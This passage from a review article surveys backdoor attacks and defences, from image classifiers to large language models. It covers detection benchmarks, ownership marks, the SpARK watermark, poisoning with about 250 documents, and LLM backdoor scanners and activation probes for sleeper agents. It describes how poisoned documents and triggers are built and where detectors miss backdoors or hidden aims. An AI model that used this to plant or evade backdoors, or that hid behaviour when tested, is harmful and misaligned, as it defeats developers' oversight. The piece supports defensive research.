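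| Dataset | BadNets pictures caught | False alarms, BadNets test | ReFool pictures caught | False alarms, ReFool test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

Doan and colleagues put the false-alarm rate in the BadNets tests below 3%, but in their own Tiny ImageNet result the system rejects a third of clean pictures, which would make it unusable. That rate is also puzzling, because two limits set at the 90th and 10th percentiles should together flag no more than about 20% of clean pictures.

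The method worked better for cleaning a poisoned training set. The team trained a model on the suspect data, used it to find and remove triggered pictures, and trained again on the rest. The success rate of a patch attack fell from above 96% to 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level with ten classes, and to about 0.5% on the other two datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 1%. A company that trains its own model could use this method without any data it knows to be clean.

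The team had already published LIRA and Wasserstein Backdoor by then, but the main detection results for the defence cover only BadNets and ReFool. Testing it on the team's own stronger attacks would have been much more informative.

### Small datasets and mismatched opponents

That choice is typical of the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. About 73% of the papers relied on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most tested visible triggers with wrong labels.

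The attack papers have a similar bias. LIRA's largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels across, and the main automated defences it was tested against were Neural Cleanse and STRIP, both from 2019. Attack and defence papers both tend to show new methods beating older ones from the other side, so their results can be correct and still exaggerate how strong the new methods are.

How well a defence works depends heavily on the size of the dataset. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, several defences worked well on the digits and reasonably well on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. On ImageNet-1K, nearly all of them either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, sometimes reducing clean accuracy almost to zero. The exception was Metasift, which kept attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But Metasift works on the data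 before training, so it can't help a company that has bought a finished model.

Abad and colleagues tested WaNet but not LIRA, and used every defence with its default settings. They acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. A specialist who adjusted the settings for ImageNet-1K might get better results, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble telling which settings had worked.

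Shared benchmarks should make such comparisons easier. BackdoorBench's *attack.LIRA* page documents LIRA as part of a public toolkit, so any team can include it in a test. But Xu and colleagues found that the toolkit's LIRA model for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 62.5% before any defence is applied, compared with 94% in the original paper. Fine-tuning raises the accuracy of damaged models like this one to between 90% and 93.5%, so the defence appears to improve accuracy by about 30 points. A buyer would have rejected the model for its low accuracy before looking for a backdoor, and a defence's success against it is weak evidence of how that defence would perform against LIRA as published.

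Xu and colleagues propose running each defence on a matching model trained on almost no poisoned pictures and with no working backdoor. They tested eight defences this way on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets attack. Seven reduced the matching model's accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and the eighth usually destroyed it.

A company that cleans every model it buys would also lose accuracy on the ones without backdoors. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the same losses applied, I-BAU would lower the accuracy of the other 999 by nearly six points each. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy much less. Many buyers do it anyway to adapt a model to their own data, so a malicious supplier can expect it and prepare the backdoor to survive.

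## What backdoors mean for trust in large generative models

In a generative model, which produces text, code or images, a backdoor's payload can be anything from gibberish to an answer the model should have refused to give. Doan's two workshops shifted toward these models as the field did.

The shift toward generative models was well under way by the NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. On the schedule that Doan and colleagues published, four of the five contributed talks dealt with generative models. Two were about language models and two were about diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. One of the diffusion talks described poisoning that leads a model to breach copyright. Invited speaker Florian Tramèr discussed jailbreak backdoors planted through the human feedback used in training, and Bo Li, also invited, discussed backdoors in large language models. Judging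 by its title in ML Anthology, Doan's own poster presented the single-class attack that became *Wicked Oddities*, which targets image classifiers.

### Backdoors as "a foe and a friend"

The workshop's subtitle called the backdoor "a foe and a friend". The foe is the malicious supplier's attack. The organisers also pointed to studies that use backdoors for good purposes and invited papers on more such uses.

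Backdoors can also be used to prove ownership. Someone who sells a dataset or a model can plant a harmless backdoor in it, then try the trigger on a rival's product. Suppose a classifier built independently would give the owner's secret label to one in ten pictures containing the trigger. It would give that label ten times in a row by chance only about once in ten billion tests, so that result from a rival's product would be strong evidence of copying.

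The choice of trigger matters because if it fooled untampered models 60% of the time, as *IBA*'s noise sometimes did, an innocent rival would fail the ten-picture test about once in 165 tries. An ownership mark must also survive fine-tuning, so an honest owner would want the same resilience that Pham and colleagues gave their attacks. A buyer who scrubs every model for backdoors may erase the mark too.

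A defender can also use a backdoor as a trapdoor by training an easy shortcut into the classifier. An attacker searching for adversarial examples tends to find that shortcut before any natural weakness. The defender knows what the shortcut looks like inside the network and can flag inputs that use it.

The organisers also hoped that backdoors would help researchers understand how networks work. A planted backdoor is useful for this because the researcher already knows the cause and the effect and only has to find what connects them. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris planted harmless triggers that made language models continue English text in French or German. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the output. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language.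 A feature that helps a defender detect a trigger is therefore not necessarily the one to remove.

### Marks in generated text

The 2023 call also mentioned marks on generated content. One such mark, a text watermark, is a statistical pattern in the words a model writes. It needs no trigger and can show that a particular text came from a particular model, whereas an ownership backdoor can show that someone copied a model or its data.

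Doan is the last author of *SpARK* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text watermarks. The team described the method in *Less is More* (2024). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many earlier watermarks use a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then steer the model towards green tokens throughout the text. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. This steering makes the writing worse because the best token is often not on the list.

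SpARK steers the model only at scattered places that the detector can find again. There are two versions:

- **SpARK-P** identifies each finished word's part of speech. After a word of the chosen type, such as a verb, the next token must come from a green list containing 5% of the vocabulary.
- **SpARK-R** turns each token into a number with a secret function. If the number is divisible by six, the program replaces the token with one from a green list containing 10% of the vocabulary.

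The detector ignores the rest of the text and applies a standard test for proportions:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of places checked, s is the number of green tokens among them, and γ (gamma) is the green list's share of the vocabulary. In an invented text with 40 verbs, chance alone would put green tokens after about two of them, whereas SpARK-P puts one after each, so z is about 28. If someone rewrites the text and only ten green tokens remain, z is still 5.8, far higher than chance would explain. If only four remain, z falls to about 1.5, which is too low to detect the watermark.

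Hoang and colleagues tested the method on long answers and summaries. They measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a reference text. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Hard, SelfHash and SWEET are earlier watermarks.

| Watermark | Quality lost, answers | Quality lost, summaries | Detected after swapping half the words for synonyms | Detected after paraphrasing |
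|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard | 22.4% | 29.1% | 51.1% | 53.0% |
| SelfHash | 40.9% | 46.6% | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| SWEET | 12.6% | 22.7% | 53.9% | 69.1% |
| SpARK-P, verbs | 12.6% | 10.7% | 72.4% | 54.3% |
| SpARK-P, determiners | 11.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| SpARK-R | 15.7% | 18.9% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

Every method in the table caught at least 99.5% of the watermarked texts before any rewriting. SpARK's clearest gain is in summaries, where the verb and determiner versions lose about half as much quality as SWEET. On answers, SWEET does as well as the verb version. The team ranks its three part-of-speech versions in the top three for quality on Llama 2, but the noun version came fourth on both tasks. SpARK's advantage was larger on Phi-3, a smaller model, where the verb version lost 5.2% in quality on answers, compared with 10.7% for the best earlier method.

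False alarms are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to use the method. With determiners, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of unwatermarked summaries on Llama 2, while Hard and SWEET flagged none. At that rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would accuse 20 students. The team could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more watermarked text. The team also acknowledges that short answers may contain too few suitable words to mark.

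SpARK changes how a program picks tokens but doesn't change the model's parameters, so someone who has a copy of the model can run it without the watermark. Finding the watermark in a text also doesn't show whether the model that produced it has a backdoor.

### The hypothesis about training data

By 2025, backdoors were only one part of the programme. ICML's *Data in Generative Models* (2025) set out the hypothesis that trustworthy generative models must start with high-quality, responsibly managed data. Doan summarised this hypothesis in one line near the top of his announcement.

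The organisers named three risks. Sensitive information in training data can violate people's privacy, attackers can use the data to plant backdoors or otherwise poison a model, and biased data can lead to unfair results. They argued that most safety research examines models' properties, and that studying the data would reveal threats this research had missed. They also invited work on memorisation, in which a model stores pieces of its training data, and on contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data and inflate the model's scores.

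The best evidence for the hypothesis came three months after the workshop. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a payload of random tokens.

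The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, for instance 0.1%, which here would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

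The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Obeying harmful requests is more serious than producing gibberish, but the attacker has to get the poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset, which is usually smaller and easier to guard than the public web.

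These results make poisoning look much more practical than did the 10% rates used in many of Doan's image experiments, but they don't yet amount to a complete attack on a commercial model. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and the team did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, though nothing in the results suggests that greater size protects a model.

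The hypothesis is right about where a developer who trains on web text should begin, but quality is a poor measure of safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that quality filters removed many openly harmful examples but kept some polished ones that still weakened a model's safety training.

### Suppliers who control the model

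Good data handling offers little protection to a buyer whose supplier is the attacker. A supplier who runs the training, like the attacker in LIRA and the main Marksman experiments, can collect excellent data, document it honestly and add the triggers later, so an audit of the original dataset would not reveal the problem. The 2025 hypothesis therefore does not cover this kind of attacker, which Doan studied in his first work on backdoors.

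NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates the two problems in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For poisoned data, it recommends that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file. A developer can then check that nobody has replaced the content since publication, for instance by buying an expired web address on the dataset's list. A matching hash doesn't show that the original content was clean. NIST also recommends filtering but warns that poisoned examples may be very hard to find in a large collection.

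NIST offers much less help with models that are already poisoned when the buyer receives them. It calls robustness against such supply-chain attacks "a critical open problem" and notes that some backdoors persist through fine-tuning and safety training. The buyer then has to examine the model itself, as with image classifiers, where older defences had uneven results.

### Detection in large language models

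Several newer tools do this without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on what the model has memorised. When given only the special markers that structure a chat, a poisoned model tends to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted its backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks suspicious strings out of these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

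The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That is a good result for a tool that needs no retraining, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no false alarms. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works less well when the payload varies, as with insecure code, and may miss triggers that owners planted as fingerprints. If the scanner can miss a harmless ownership mark, it might also miss a malicious backdoor built the same way.

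Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had given a dangerous hidden behaviour. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The classifier's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The method can detect an attack as it begins, but it can't certify beforehand that a model has no backdoor, and its success on one purpose-built model may not carry over to a backdoor designed to evade it.

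Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the public model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. An auditor then reads the prompts with the largest differences.

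The team measured how well this ranking put relevant prompts first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, while a random order scored 0.18. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger string, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had made sure the prompt pool included some topics near the triggers. They also checked one of their own backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on and found only weak signs of them.

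Haselhorst and colleagues apply the same method to behaviour that no outsider planted. A person chooses a backdoor's trigger and payload, but a model would acquire a hidden aim during training without anyone intending it, and might conceal that aim when tested. Doan's backdoor papers deal with human attackers, and no title on ML Anthology's list concerns hidden aims. The closest is a 2025 paper on reward over-optimisation, where training pushes a model too far towards an imperfect measure of quality.

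### Living with an untrusted model

NIST's most practical advice is to treat a model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the harm its output can do. This doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. For example, a company might let a coding assistant propose changes but require a person or a separate program to check them before release. The checks also help against ordinary mistakes, though a reviewer could still miss a subtle flaw, and checking uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

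How much of this a company needs depends partly on how likely an attack is. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out because the attacker needs control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning after release, and NIST mentions no secret trigger. NIST published this assessment seven months before Souly and colleagues showed how few documents an attacker might need.
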